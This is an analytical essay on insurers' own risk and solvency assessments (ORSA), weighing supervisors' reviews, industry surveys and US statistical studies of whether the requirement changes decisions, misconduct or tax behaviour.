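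An insurer that understates its capital needs to the supervisor may also have to mislead its own board, because an examiner can compare what each was told. A dishonest manager is safest giving the directors the same low figure, but then the analysis can't improve their decisions. Fear of the supervisor can therefore make the ORSA useless within the insurer as well as making the report dishonest.

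The model leaves out pride, professional standards and the possibility that a manager simply wants to tell the truth. It also treats the chance of a demand as fixed, but insurers have to guess it from what they hear about other firms. One well-known case of a supervisor punishing a candid insurer could change many firms' reports the following year.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper, argues that monitoring could either raise or lower the pollution that factories report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Verification is harder for an ORSA because the amount of capital an insurer needs, unlike a factory's emissions, cannot be measured.

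### Evidence from pollution planning

The closest test of the theory outside insurance comes from US state laws on toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law of 1989 to a group of childhood leukaemia cases that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. Campaigners looked likely to win bans on many chemicals, and industry negotiated a planning law instead. Factories must study how they use toxic chemicals, plan how to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they do not have to carry it out.

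Like the US ORSA law, this law requires firms to do an analysis but not to follow it, and it keeps the results from the public. The main difference is that a state-authorised planner certifies the factory's plan, whereas one of the insurer's own executives signs the ORSA Summary Report.

In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. This supports the idea that planning reveals changes managers want to make, although the factories reported on themselves and might have made some of the changes anyway. Massachusetts also credited its law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many other New England states had better-than-average falls without a comparable law.

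*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provided a stronger test by comparing plants in states with and without planning laws of this kind. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s, and the study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. According to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research project behind the study, plants under the laws had larger falls in the weight of toxic chemicals released than other plants and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

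Comparing changes removes fixed differences between states, such as one having dirtier industries, but not the effect of pressures that grew at the same time as the laws. Massachusetts adopted its law amid public anger about contamination, and that anger could have made factories cleaner even without the plans. The progress report also gives only the direction of the effects, not their size or duration.

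How long an effect lasts matters for the dispute about decay, but would be hard to interpret. Factories probably find the cheapest improvements first, so an effect that fades after a few years could mean either that they ran out of good ideas or that they began to resubmit old plans. An insurer's risks change whenever it sells a new product or the climate shifts, so insurers should not run out of useful ORSA findings in the same way.

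Another paper from the same project raises doubts about the data. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a threshold amount. A factory just above the threshold could use slightly less, stop reporting, and appear to have eliminated its releases. Stavins and Miller report that this may account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. It should affect the comparison across states less, since factories everywhere faced reporting thresholds. But factories in states that required planning had an additional reason to drop below a threshold if doing so also freed them from planning.

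The evidence from food safety is weaker. US meat inspectors examined the hazard plans of 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, usually because the analysis of hazards was incomplete. Yet government tests found between 10% and 60% less salmonella than before the planning rules, depending on the product. The government had introduced salmonella limits alongside the planning duty, and the limits may have caused much of this drop, so it doesn't show that bad plans work. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

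The fish inspectors' experience fits the critics' fears better. Inspectors visited each processor about once a year and usually checked a single product line. In about half the cases that line was idle, so they could review only the paperwork. A supervisor who reads an ORSA report without seeing how the insurer makes decisions is in a similar position.

In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude from the environmental research that requiring or encouraging firms to plan can improve their performance, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend on planning as its main protection. That is a good argument for keeping the SCR alongside the ORSA. The pollution results are also better evidence about whether firms will use their assessments than about whether they will be candid in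 them, because using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money, while admitting a need for more capital usually costs an insurer money.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts may be right about different firms. Coglianese and Nash describe research by Robert Kagan that sorted managers at pulp and paper mills in four countries into five types, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to "laggards" who resisted even their basic duties. Insurers probably vary as much, so the useful question is which behaviour is more common and whether that changes over time.

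Supporters and critics of required self-assessment would both expect insurers to hire more risk managers, set up committees and write longer reports, but they disagree about what happens next. These early changes are some of the most visible evidence, but they cannot show whether the requirement works or decays.

| Observation | If the duty improves decisions | If the duty produces only documents |
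|---|---|---|
| Reports from different insurers | Become more distinct as each firm learns about its own risks | Become more alike as firms copy wording that supervisors accept |
| Insurers with weak risk management beforehand | Change their prices, reinsurance or investments the most | Gain new committees but take the same risks |
| Projections that prove wrong | Lead to different assumptions the next year | Reappear with new dates |
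| The insurer's own capital figure after another firm's add-on becomes known | Continues to follow the insurer's risks | Moves towards the SCR |
| Effort when the supervisor asks for less | Continues where directors find the work useful | Falls to the new minimum |

The EU's lighter rules for small insurers will soon make it possible to check the last of these. Insurers that qualify will be able to do an ORSA every two years instead of every year. If many keep doing one every year, their boards probably find it worth the cost. If nearly all switch to every two years, that is weaker evidence for the critics, because a small insurer whose risks barely change may sensibly decide that this is enough. Qualifying insurers that are growing fast or entering a new market will be more telling, because their directors have the most to learn from an annual assessment.

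## What supervisors and insurers report

Supervisors' and insurers' accounts of how ORSAs work in practice offer a first check on these theories. Supervisors have reviewed the reports that insurers send them and published the faults they found, and consultancies have surveyed the people who carry out the assessments. A weakness that both sources describe is harder to dismiss, but neither source can show that boards own their risks, because supervisors mostly see documents and insurers are judging their own work.

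### The first year under Solvency II

EIOPA (2017) gathered the observations of 31 national supervisors in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway up to the end of 2016, the first year in which Solvency II applied. EIOPA did not count insurers and described how common each fault was in words such as "some" and "the majority", so its findings are a better guide to where the problems lay than to how widespread they were.

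EIOPA found that most insurers had a working process, with staff responsible for it and projections that looked far enough ahead. Small insurers struggled more, especially with their ORSA policies and the quality of their data. The more serious problem was that directors did not seem fully involved and so failed to challenge crucial parts of the work, which affected the risk assessment and the stress tests. EIOPA also reported that most boards' strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA's results, and concluded that this fell short of Article 45(4).

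On this account, the typical European insurer in 2016 had ORSA procedures but didn't use them to make decisions, as Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling predicts. But many new procedures don't affect decisions in their first year, and a board that had settled its business plan before the first ORSA had little left to decide. One year of observations isn't enough to tell whether the cause was decoupling or the newness of the ORSA.

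EIOPA's other main complaint was that insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula for their own capital figures. Some reports also left out the required comparison between the insurer's risks and the formula's assumptions. EIOPA expected every insurer to differ at least slightly from the average insurer the formula assumes. Each insurer should therefore describe the differences in words and, if they are significant, also estimate their effect on its capital needs.

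EIOPA suggested that small insurers, which may not be able to afford a model of their own, apply their own method only to their most important risks, or use estimates. The invented flood insurer, for example, could study floods and its commercial buildings closely and keep the formula for everything else.

When a parent company designed the ORSA for a whole group, the subsidiaries' reports did not always reflect local risks adequately. For example, an extra €30 million of flood risk is small for a parent with own funds of €20 billion, but it is a fifth of the own funds of a subsidiary with €150 million. EIOPA wanted subsidiaries to run their own ORSA process and cover such risks whether or not they mattered to the group.

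By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 supervisors had given individual insurers feedback on their ORSAs, 20 had given public feedback to the industry, 18 had done both, and six had done neither. An insurer that gets no feedback can't tell whether its supervisor found the report satisfactory or never read it. If the report went unread, the insurer has less reason to work hard on the next one.

### Ireland's review of larger insurers

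The Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) described a review of ORSA reports from insurers that the bank rated as high or medium-high impact. The bank worked only from the reports and did not publish how many it read. It found the ORSA process well established at most insurers and increasingly embedded, but several of the faults it listed were basic.

The clearest weakness was in reverse stress tests. A reverse stress test starts with the insurer's failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with an event and calculates the loss. Some Irish insurers had submitted reverse stress tests that threatened neither their SCR nor their Minimum Capital Requirement, a lower limit below which an insurer may lose its licence. The flood insurer has own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its reverse test should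 look for events that cost more than €50 million. A €20 million storm would leave it with €130 million, still above its SCR, so testing one would not show what could cause it to fail.

Many insurers also tested one risk at a time. The central bank gave the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of an event that could hit investments, claims and sales together. Many insurers belonged to international groups and simply assumed that the group would support them with capital, cash or computer systems after a shock. This can make the assessment pointless, because any shortfall disappears if the insurer assumes its parent will cover it. The bank wanted insurers to examine whether this help was feasible, and suggested including the loss of group support in their scenarios.

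Few insurers had compared their earlier projections with what later happened, so the bank did this itself for a sample. It found that insurers tended to overestimate their SCR and underestimate their own funds. For example, if the flood insurer forecasts an SCR of €115 million and own funds of €160 million, its projected ratio is 139%. If the SCR turns out to be €110 million and own funds €165 million, the actual ratio is 150%, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

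This counts against the theory that insurers make their capital position look better than it is. The bank thought insurers might have overestimated their sales and underestimated their profit margins. A cautious forecast does little harm to an insurer with plenty of capital, and it makes next year's results look good. But the bank tested only the base case, in which business goes as planned. An insurer that wants to avoid a demand for more capital would gain most by understating its worst losses or its own capital need, and a comparison of ordinary years can't reveal either.

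The bank did like that some insurers attached an ORSA record to the report, covering the board's challenges, the decisions in which it used the assessment, and the actions that followed. The bank wrote that this record "proves" how far the insurer has embedded the process in its risk management. "Proves" is too strong, because the record has the same weakness as board minutes, but a supervisor can at least check the listed actions.

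Later Irish reviews of related subjects found similar weaknesses. The law firm Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter for September 2022* (2022) summarises a review of climate risk in a sample of ORSAs. After that review, the Central Bank of Ireland told insurers to connect their climate risk assessments to their strategy and to manage the risks instead of only monitoring them. Arthur Cox's *CBI Insurance Newsletter for December 2022* (2022) summarises a review of recovery plans, which set out how an insurer would restore its finances in a crisis. The bank again found scenarios that were too mild and insurers that depended too much on their groups.

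### Unanimous answers from the Isle of Man

The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers much smaller risks. The island is outside the EU, but its rules also require an ORSA and an SCR. Between September 2023 and February 2024, the authority collected questionnaires from 93 low-impact non-life insurers and reviewed the documents of ten of them more closely.

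All 93 insurers said that their boards had steered the assessment, challenged the results and approved the report, and 99% said that the report linked their risks and risk limits to their own capital needs. But 48% had not considered whether they needed capital or other resources beyond the regulatory requirement. A board that had challenged the results would probably have raised this question. The authority responded that insurers should not use the SCR as a substitute for an assessment based on their own risks.

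None of the insurers found that its risks differed materially from the formula's assumptions. More than half were in a licence class exempt from making the comparison, and did not make it. The rest may all have been right, since a small difference would not count as material, but they could also have given the same answer because a standard paragraph was copied from one report to the next.

Some insurers did not adequately explain their choice of forecast period. The island's governance code requires a period that suits the insurer's risks and business planning. Just over half the insurers looked one year ahead, and some of them gave the code as their only reason. Another 26% looked three years ahead, and most of these also cited the code. The code can't have required both periods, so citing it did not explain why either was suitable.

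Of the 93 insurers, 88% had a policy of holding more capital than their SCR, and a significant number aimed for the same target, 150% of the SCR. A round figure used by many different firms is more likely to be a convention than the result of separate assessments. The authority asked each insurer to base its target on its own business and record the reasons. It also found that 29% ran no reverse stress test, although the code requires an ORSA to include such tests.

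The authority listed features of a good report, including clear responsibilities with the dates on which people met them, a record of the board's challenges and their outcome, and a clear statement of future actions. It also wanted reports to be concise and free of vague statements. It did not publish a comparison of the insurers' claims about their boards with the ten sets of documents, so the 100% figure is still only the insurers' claim.

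### Supervisors under review

Weak assessments can also reflect weak supervision. The IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) rated supervisors and their rules but did not examine any insurer's ORSA. Sixty-seven authorities answered a questionnaire, and seven experts, mostly from other supervisors, assigned the ratings. The authorities then commented on their draft results.

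The basic standard is that a supervisor should require insurers to perform an ORSA regularly. Of the authorities, 64% fully complied and 28% did not comply at all, an unusually sharp split that arose because several had no such requirement. More than a fifth also failed the standard that makes an insurer's board and senior managers responsible for the ORSA. In Western Europe, where an ORSA duty is common, every authority observed the overall principle fully or largely, so missing rules can't be the main reason for European complaints about passive boards.

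The peer review also collected examples of how supervisors use ORSAs. One authority in the offshore and Caribbean region looks for clear signs that the results feed back into the insurer's strategy, and meets the chief risk officers of its high-impact insurers every year. Some authorities look back at how an insurer responded when a new risk emerged. This is a good test because the insurer didn't know at the time which decisions its supervisor would later examine.

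A Western European authority compares the scenarios of similar insurers to find outliers. The comparison can reveal a test that is far too mild, but insurers that know about it may move their scenarios towards the average. If nearly every insurer in a region underestimates the same flood, the comparison will not reveal the error, and an insurer with a realistic estimate will look like the outlier.

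Some authorities do more than give feedback. One in Western Europe barred an insurer from paying dividends because it had not explained its capital and liquidity well enough, and one in Asia-Oceania required insurers with serious weaknesses in governance, risk culture and risk management to hold extra capital. A dividend ban gives shareholders an immediate reason to care about the quality of the assessment. Because this ban was a response to a poor explanation, it also encourages insurers to explain more, whereas a capital add-on based on an insurer's candid estimate discourages candour.

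### Why documents can't settle the question

According to EIOPA, some supervisors gave their feedback at board meetings or during on-site inspections in 2016. But to assess a whole market, they depend mainly on reports and questionnaires, so they usually see the record of a board's discussion rather than the discussion itself.

Supervisors who rely on board records to report progress can misidentify which boards challenge their ORSAs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 out of 100 boards seriously challenge their ORSAs, and 80% of these, or 48, leave a good record of it. Of the other 40 boards, 30%, or 12, have a similar record because someone wrote it for the supervisor. The supervisor therefore counts 60 boards that challenge their ORSAs. The total is correct, but it includes 12 boards that did not seriously challenge their ORSAs and omits 12 that did.

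The supervisor then tells the industry that it wants evidence of challenge. The next year, 95% of the active boards and 80% of the passive ones leave a record. The supervisor finds $57 + 32 = 89$ records and reports a large improvement, although no board has changed its behaviour. The chance that a recorded challenge is real has fallen from 80% to 64%.

The law firm William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025* reports that, after reviewing life insurers' operational resilience (their ability to keep working through disruptions), the Central Bank of Ireland wanted board minutes to show robust discussion and challenge. The request is reasonable because a supervisor can't credit a discussion that left no record. But if later reviews find better minutes, the discussions themselves may not have improved.

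Supervisors also have their own reasons for what they publish. They carry out reviews to list needed improvements, so they give more space to faults than to good work. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority warned that it reported only exceptions and that silence did not mean approval. EIOPA, however, wrote the ORSA guidelines, so it had some interest in reporting that insurers were making progress. This makes its criticism of boards more credible than its praise for their procedures.

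### What Swiss insurers said

FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, required insurers to carry out an ORSA from 2016. They must project at least three years ahead and include a scenario that would threaten the firm's existence. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the audit and consulting firm Mazars surveyed insurers after each of the first two rounds.

*ORSA Schweiz* (2017) concluded that insurers had introduced the ORSA but had hardly embedded it in their decisions. The study drew on a first questionnaire, which 36 insurers answered in March and April 2017, and on interviews with 11 people responsible for ORSAs. At 67% of the larger insurers, the board had confirmed that the chosen scenarios represented the firm's overall risk, compared with 29% of the smaller ones. Most direct insurers (those that sell to the public) and health insurers had paid for outside help.

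The results were more positive a year later. For *ORSA Schweiz*, Zeier Röschmann, Barth, Becker and colleagues (2018) again received answers from 36 insurers, mainly from heads of risk management and finance, and interviewed nine people from six companies. Two thirds of the insurers called the ORSA a real benefit. Most said they included it in strategic decisions, and only a minority described it as essentially a compliance exercise. Mazars' *ORSA Survey 2018* (2018) summed this up as "a positive picture".

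The improvement may be partly real, since insurers had a second year to practise. But the questionnaires were anonymous, and the mix of respondents changed, with health insurers falling from about a third of the sample in 2017 to about a quarter in 2018. With 36 firms, a few different respondents can move a percentage noticeably. An insurer can also include the ORSA in a decision without changing the decision because of it.

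The 2018 survey gave more direct evidence about decisions when it asked what had changed because of the ORSA. About a third of direct insurers and nearly half of reinsurers and health insurers had adjusted their strategy or planning process. Some health insurers had changed their risk tolerance or investments. The ORSA seemed to have had less influence on pricing and on which risks insurers accepted, and only a few respondents had changed their reinsurance.

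This does not fit well with the theory that insurers act on what they learn when it is profitable, since prices and reinsurance should then be among the first things to change. One explanation is that insurers already managed both carefully. An interviewee said that 95% of the processes had existed before the ORSA, and that only the report and the existence-threatening scenario were new. The other explanation is that the assessment never reached the people who set prices. Both would lead to the same survey answer, so the survey can't be used to choose between them.

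Insurers found the existence-threatening scenario the hardest part. Many combined several scenarios or increased the losses until the firm was close to insolvency, and respondents often thought the result was abstract and unrealistic. The Irish central bank had criticised reverse tests that were too mild. A test that multiplies losses until the insurer fails is severe enough, but it doesn't identify a believable event that the board could prepare for.

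Insurers with higher capital ratios tended to find it harder to persuade their own organisation that the ORSA was worthwhile. This surprised the researchers, but a simple explanation is that a firm with three times the capital it needs stays solvent in almost every scenario, so its managers stop paying attention. The link may also be a coincidence, since only 31 insurers gave their ratios and the researchers compared many pairs of answers.

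A quarter of the insurers, mostly smaller ones, assessed their future using only the regulatory measure of capital. One of the others added profit to its projections and found that this interested the chief executive. Executives use profit and sales to run their firms, so an assessment that covers only solvency may go unused even if its figures are excellent.

Some respondents blamed the supervisor for making the assessment less their own. One said that FINMA's feedback had made the report much longer, and that its demands for particular statements contradicted the idea of an own assessment. Smaller insurers wanted clearer rules and found the technical work harder, so giving every insurer more freedom may help large ones but leave small ones without enough guidance.

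### Ireland ten years on

Milliman's *2024 ORSA barometer survey for insurers in Ireland* (2024) had more than 100 participants from insurers, consultancies and other firms. Participants were individuals, so one company could have supplied several answers. Milliman is an actuarial consultancy that carries out ORSA reviews.

Nearly 90% of participants gave four or five out of five to the statement that boards and senior managers understand the ORSA's output well. Agreement was strongest among senior executives and independent directors, who were partly rating their own understanding. Participants most often reported using the ORSA for decisions on dividends, growth and capital. Fewer mentioned reinsurance or investments.

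Senior executives and independent directors ranked the ORSA's use in strategic decisions as the area most in need of improvement, while actuaries and finance staff ranked the efficiency of their models first. No group was very dissatisfied, since average scores for needed improvement were between two and three out of five. The directors' answer is still informative, because they are responsible for using the assessment and had little to gain by admitting that they should use it more.

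Milliman did not ask how insurers had used the ORSA, but some participants left comments. They generally described it as a way to understand the risks of a strategic decision, not necessarily as a cause of strategic change. Milliman's consultants had come to the same view a few months earlier. In *10 years of ORSA*, Clarke, Glynn and Bowler (2024) wrote that the ORSA had led many client companies to buy reinsurance or take other steps to manage their capital, but had led far fewer to make strategic decisions, such as launching a product or entering a new country.

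That standard is too demanding. An ORSA tests plans that others propose, so it is unlikely to be the source of a new product, and Article 45(4) requires only that the board take the results into account. A fairer measure is how often an insurer reduced, delayed or dropped a plan after seeing the results. The Irish and Swiss surveys did not publish this figure.

### How far to trust the insurers

Many of the respondents run the ORSA and had reason to speak well of it, since a chief risk officer who called it useless would be criticising a large part of their own job. People who find the ORSA pointless may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

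The sponsors also had a commercial interest in the results. ZHAW's project page, *Study on the implementation of the new own risk and solvency assessment*, lists Mazars as the funding partner, and two of the 2018 survey's five authors worked for the firm. Milliman's article predicted that insurers that invested in their models would be more successful, and it ended by inviting readers to get in touch. A consultancy benefits most if insurers value the ORSA but think theirs needs improvement, which is roughly what both firms reported.

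The answers still have some value despite these interests. Many Swiss insurers in the ZHAW project also described a new duty to publish a report on their financial condition as a compulsory exercise that added little, so they were willing to criticise regulation. Their better opinion of the ORSA probably reflects some real benefit, although it doesn't show that the benefit reaches the board.

Supervisors and insurers disagree partly because they mean different things by "use". An insurer can truthfully say that it used the ORSA for its dividend if its staff calculated how the payment would affect its capital. A supervisor reviewing the same decision might accurately report that the ORSA was not used, because it looked for a smaller dividend or a record of why the board had kept the original one and found neither.

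The evidence is stronger where these sources agree. EIOPA and the first Swiss survey both reported in 2017 that insurers had built the ORSA process but not connected it firmly to decisions. The Irish central bank and Milliman's consultants both found that few insurers check their old projections. Milliman's consultants had read the bank's review, but said it matched their own experience with clients. Some insurers in Switzerland and Ireland complained that regulatory demands crowd out the firm's own view, while supervisors complained that insurers rely on the regulator's formula. The two complaints may be connected, since a firm that spends its time on required topics has less time for its own.

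### Faults that faded and faults that lasted

No study followed the same insurers from 2016 onwards. The reviews cover firms of different sizes in different countries, and the Isle of Man's code dates from 2021, so its insurers may have had less practice than Irish ones. Even so, some early problems appear less often in later reports, while others recur.

| Fault | Earlier report | Later report |
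|---|---|---|
| No proper ORSA policy | A difficulty for small insurers in 2016 (EIOPA) | 91 of 93 small insurers have one (Isle of Man Financial Services Authority) |
| Insurers take the business plan as given | Common when Solvency II began (Clarke and colleagues) | Best practice is to challenge the plan early (Clarke and colleagues) |
| Own capital need taken from the formula | Overreliance in some cases in 2016 (EIOPA) | 48% did not consider extra resources (Isle of Man Financial Services Authority) |
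| Weak or missing reverse stress tests | Some threatened no capital requirement in 2021 (Central Bank of Ireland) | 29% ran none (Isle of Man Financial Services Authority) |
| Too much reliance on the parent company | Common in 2021 (Central Bank of Ireland) | Found again in recovery plans in 2022 (Arthur Cox) |
| Little effect on strategy | Most boards in 2016 (EIOPA) | Directors' first choice for improvement in 2024 (Milliman) |

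Repeating the same scenarios every year is another fault that has become less common, at least in Ireland. Clarke and colleagues wrote that this no longer gives useful insights, and that most companies now review their scenarios annually. Many insurers concentrate on three to five scenarios in which several things go wrong together, which also addresses the central bank's complaint about testing one risk at a time. Clarke and colleagues are consultants and were describing firms that pay for advice, so other insurers may have changed less.

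In the early years, insurers generally discussed the feasibility of their business plans outside the ORSA, if at all. Irish rules then required the head of the actuarial function to give an opinion on the ORSA's projections, and Clarke and colleagues think this probably prompted boards and committees to discuss the plan more. If they are right, a specific legal duty made the assessment more useful, though boards could have held the same discussion from the start.

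The faults that have become less common are mostly ones a supervisor can see in a document, such as a missing policy or a scenario reused from last year. To fix the faults that remain, an insurer would have to reconsider a decision, imagine its own failure or doubt its parent company. Power's account of auditing predicts this pattern. A more charitable explanation is that the remaining faults are harder to fix and will take longer.

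The charitable explanation is weakest for the failure to check old projections, because a board that relied on these forecasts would want to know how accurate the last ones had been. An insurer already has last year's forecast and this year's accounts, so it can compare the two capital ratios in minutes. Clarke and colleagues point out that explaining the difference takes longer, and they care more about whether an insurer learns from events it failed to foresee. But the central bank told insurers in 2021 to make the comparison, and three years later the consultants had still seen very few do it.

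## Statistical studies of what the US mandate changed

Researchers in the United States have looked for effects of the ORSA without relying on insurers' own reports or survey answers. They compared the fines, taxes, products and share prices of insurers that had to carry out an ORSA with those of insurers that did not. If every insurer treated the ORSA only as paperwork, insurers' behaviour should not have changed when the requirement began.

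Studies of insurers that adopted ERM voluntarily are weak evidence on this question. Their results conflict. In a review of that research, Eastman and Xu (2015), *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption*, report that some studies linked ERM to a higher market value, some found no benefit, and one found a lower value. Firms also chose whether to adopt ERM, which a legal duty largely prevents. A well-run insurer may be more likely to adopt it, and might have done just as well without it.

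### Comparing insurers with and without the duty

The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in an outcome among firms under a new law and subtracts the change among firms outside it over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct*, applied this method to violations of state insurance rules. Among listed insurers large enough to need an ORSA, the share with at least one violation in a year rose from 31.2% before the duty to 43.4% after it. Among listed insurers below the premium threshold, it fell from 2.8% to 2.0%. The difference between the two changes is

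$$(43.4 - 31.2) - (2.0 - 2.8) = 13.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is the effect of the ORSA only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. The assumption is doubtful for groups that start so far apart. If stricter regulators across the country had raised every insurer's chance of a violation by a third, the figure would have risen by about ten points for large insurers and about one point for small ones. The estimated effect would then include more than nine points that the ORSA had not caused.

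States adopted the ORSA requirement in different years. Illinois adopted it in 2014 and Florida in 2016, so for two years researchers can compare large insurers supervised by Illinois with large insurers supervised by Florida that did not yet need an ORSA. These two groups are much more alike than large and small insurers are, and a nationwide change in enforcement should affect both.

The staggered dates can also bias the estimates. By 2016 the Illinois insurers had been under the duty for two years. If the duty was still raising their violations, using them as the comparison for Florida would make the effect there look too small, or even negative. Hills and colleagues therefore built a separate dataset for each year's newly covered insurers, left out those that the duty already covered, and analysed the datasets together. Because one insurer can appear in several datasets, 1,254 firm-years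 (one insurer in one year) from 139 insurers became 4,585 observations. The repeats add no evidence, and the researchers allowed for them when calculating the uncertainty of their results.

### More violations and steadier share prices

The violations come from Violation Tracker, a database run by the research group Good Jobs First that covers penalties from more than 400 state and federal agencies. Hills and colleagues used data from 2007 to 2019 and focused mainly on offences in handling claims, setting premiums or describing policies. In 2011, for example, Washington State fined Progressive $30,000 for miscalculating salvage claims. In 2010, New York fined UnitedHealth $5.05 million and ordered it to refund $114.5 million to overcharged customers.

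An insurer can profit from such conduct. If it delays a claim, it keeps the money invested for longer, and a customer who is tired of waiting may accept a lower settlement.

The researchers then adjusted for size, growth, profitability and other features, compared each insurer with itself over time, and removed changes that affected all insurers in the same year. Covered insurers became 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a violation in a given year, against an average of 26% across the sample. Allowing for the margin of error, the increase could be between roughly 2.5 and 10 points. The estimate is about half the 13-point difference in the simple comparison, which suggests that much of that difference had other causes.

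The increase became statistically significant only in the second year after a state adopted the duty. This makes sense if managers needed time to change how they handled claims and regulators needed time to notice. Covered and comparison insurers had followed similar trends before adoption. Hills and colleagues calculated that their result would hold even if departures from parallel trends after adoption were up to 1.25 times as large as the largest one before it, which is moderately reassuring.

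Over the same period, covered insurers' share prices became steadier, as the standard deviation of their monthly returns fell by about one percentage point. Insurers therefore seem to have reduced their overall risk while breaking more insurance rules. The researchers suggest that some managers turned to misconduct to make up for profits they gave up elsewhere, because the increase in violations was clearest at firms whose volatility fell. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the likelihood of a violation rose by 6.8 percentage points at those firms and 4.6 points at firms whose volatility rose, a difference that chance could easily explain.

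Hills and colleagues also looked at violations unrelated to insurance, such as breaches of workplace safety or environmental rules. An insurer gains little from an unsafe call centre, so a better estimate of the costs should not encourage it to run one. These violations fell by an estimated 0.3 points, which was not a detectable change. This makes it less likely that government agencies in general had become tougher on large insurers.

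However, it doesn't rule out that insurance regulators in particular had done so. Large health insurers also faced new federal rules under the Affordable Care Act from 2014, just as many states were adopting the ORSA. A comparison that left out health insurers would help separate the effects of the ORSA from those of the federal rules.

### What managers may have learned

Hills and colleagues explain the increase by arguing that managers had overestimated the consequences of breaking the rules. The median penalty for an insurance violation in their sample was only $15,000, although a few very large ones raised the average to about $583,000. Managers could look up past fines without an ORSA. The effects of lawsuits, bad publicity and political attention are harder to estimate, and an ORSA requires someone to bring together what several departments know about them.

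A better estimate of risk could weaken deterrence. For example, a hypothetical insurer could save $300,000 a year by paying claims more slowly. Its managers expect this would bring a $15,000 fine, and they vaguely think there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $5 million. The expected cost is $515,000, so they pay on time. For the ORSA, their staff review past cases and put the chance of a lawsuit at 2%. The expected cost falls to $115,000, so paying slowly now looks profitable, even though the law and the harm to customers haven't changed.

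The researchers had no data on what managers believed. They did obtain one insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared for its ORSA, which rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood and low in impact. So at least one insurer had considered regulatory risk and was not very concerned about it, but there was no earlier estimate to compare with its rating.

About 53% of the covered insurers had committed at least one insurance violation before the mandate began. These insurers became 10.4 percentage points more likely to have one in a given year, compared with 0.3 points for the others, a statistically significant difference. Hills and colleagues take earlier violations as a sign that a firm was already willing to break the rules and would have the most use for a better estimate of what violations would cost. Insurers with long, complex annual reports became 11.3 points more likely to have a violation,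 presumably because managers of complex firms had more to learn, while those with simpler reports showed no detectable change.

Both patterns fit the explanation, but they would also fit stricter enforcement. Regulators who impose more fines will probably impose most of them on insurers they already fine often. Complex insurers also tend to be larger and to sell more products, so more rules apply to them.

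Better information doesn't always lead to more misconduct. Hills and colleagues cite research by Heese and Pacelli, which found that misconduct fell after companies installed enterprise resource planning software. That software lets managers see and stop employee conduct they don't want, whereas an ORSA informs the managers who decide how much misconduct to risk.

### Did regulators just catch more?

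The main rival explanation is that insurers behaved as before, but regulators detected more of their violations. The lead state receives the ORSA Summary Report, so if the report helped regulators find violations, the increase should appear mostly there. Hills and colleagues found an increase of 2.7 points in the lead state, which was not statistically significant, and a significant increase of 5.3 points in the other states. They concluded that the report had not served as a guide for regulators.

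The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the difference between 2.7 and 5.3 points is not itself statistically significant. The study also compares one state with all the others combined, and an effect half as large in a single state is not small. The lead state's regulator may also share the report with other regulators.

The ORSA report probably didn't help regulators much, because it describes an insurer's main risks in general terms and contains little that would expose an underpaid claim. But the ORSA may have led insurers to keep better internal records, which could have made violations easier for examiners from any state to find. Comparing the lead state with other states can't test this possibility.

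Insurers might also have begun to report their own violations, because the ORSA brings problems to the attention of senior managers. Hills and colleagues expected self-reporting to cause only a brief rise in violations, as managers admitted old problems and corrected them, but violations stayed higher for at least five years. This argument against self-reporting as the cause assumes that insurers fix what they find. An insurer that checks a sample of its claims every year might find and report new mistakes each time.

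The researchers also used share prices to argue against self-reporting. Before the mandate, shareholder returns tended to be lower in years with more violations, and afterwards this link weakened by more than half. They infer that managers had switched to violations that would cost the firm less if discovered. They also point out that cases that begin with a whistleblower usually bring heavier penalties. But the average violation would also have become less damaging if regulators or insurers had started to catch smaller offences.

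Data on customer complaints would help distinguish worse treatment of customers from better detection by regulators. Worse treatment should have raised complaints, while better detection would give customers no new reason to complain. Without such a check, the study is good evidence that recorded violations increased, but weaker evidence that misconduct did.

### A more cautious approach to tax

Krupa (2024), in *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness*, used the same mandate to study tax aggressiveness, the use of risky tax positions to reduce a firm's bill. A tax department can judge whether the authorities might reject a position, but it is less able to judge other risks to the firm's cash flow, such as losing customers who come to see the firm as a tax dodger. Krupa found that managers learned they had underestimated these non-tax risks, and that insurers became significantly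 less aggressive.

The mandate thus appears to have made insurers more cautious about tax and more willing to risk insurance violations. This is possible if managers had been too relaxed about tax and too worried about violations. A good risk assessment should correct both errors, and a firm that became more cautious about everything would not necessarily understand its risks better.

An explanation that can account for a change in either direction is hard to prove wrong. Hills and colleagues did not predict whether misconduct would rise or fall, because earlier theory gave reasons to expect either. Researchers could test the explanation more strongly by asking managers before their first ORSA what they thought a violation would cost, then checking whether those who had overestimated the cost the most changed their behaviour the most.

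### Fewer guarantees and higher fees

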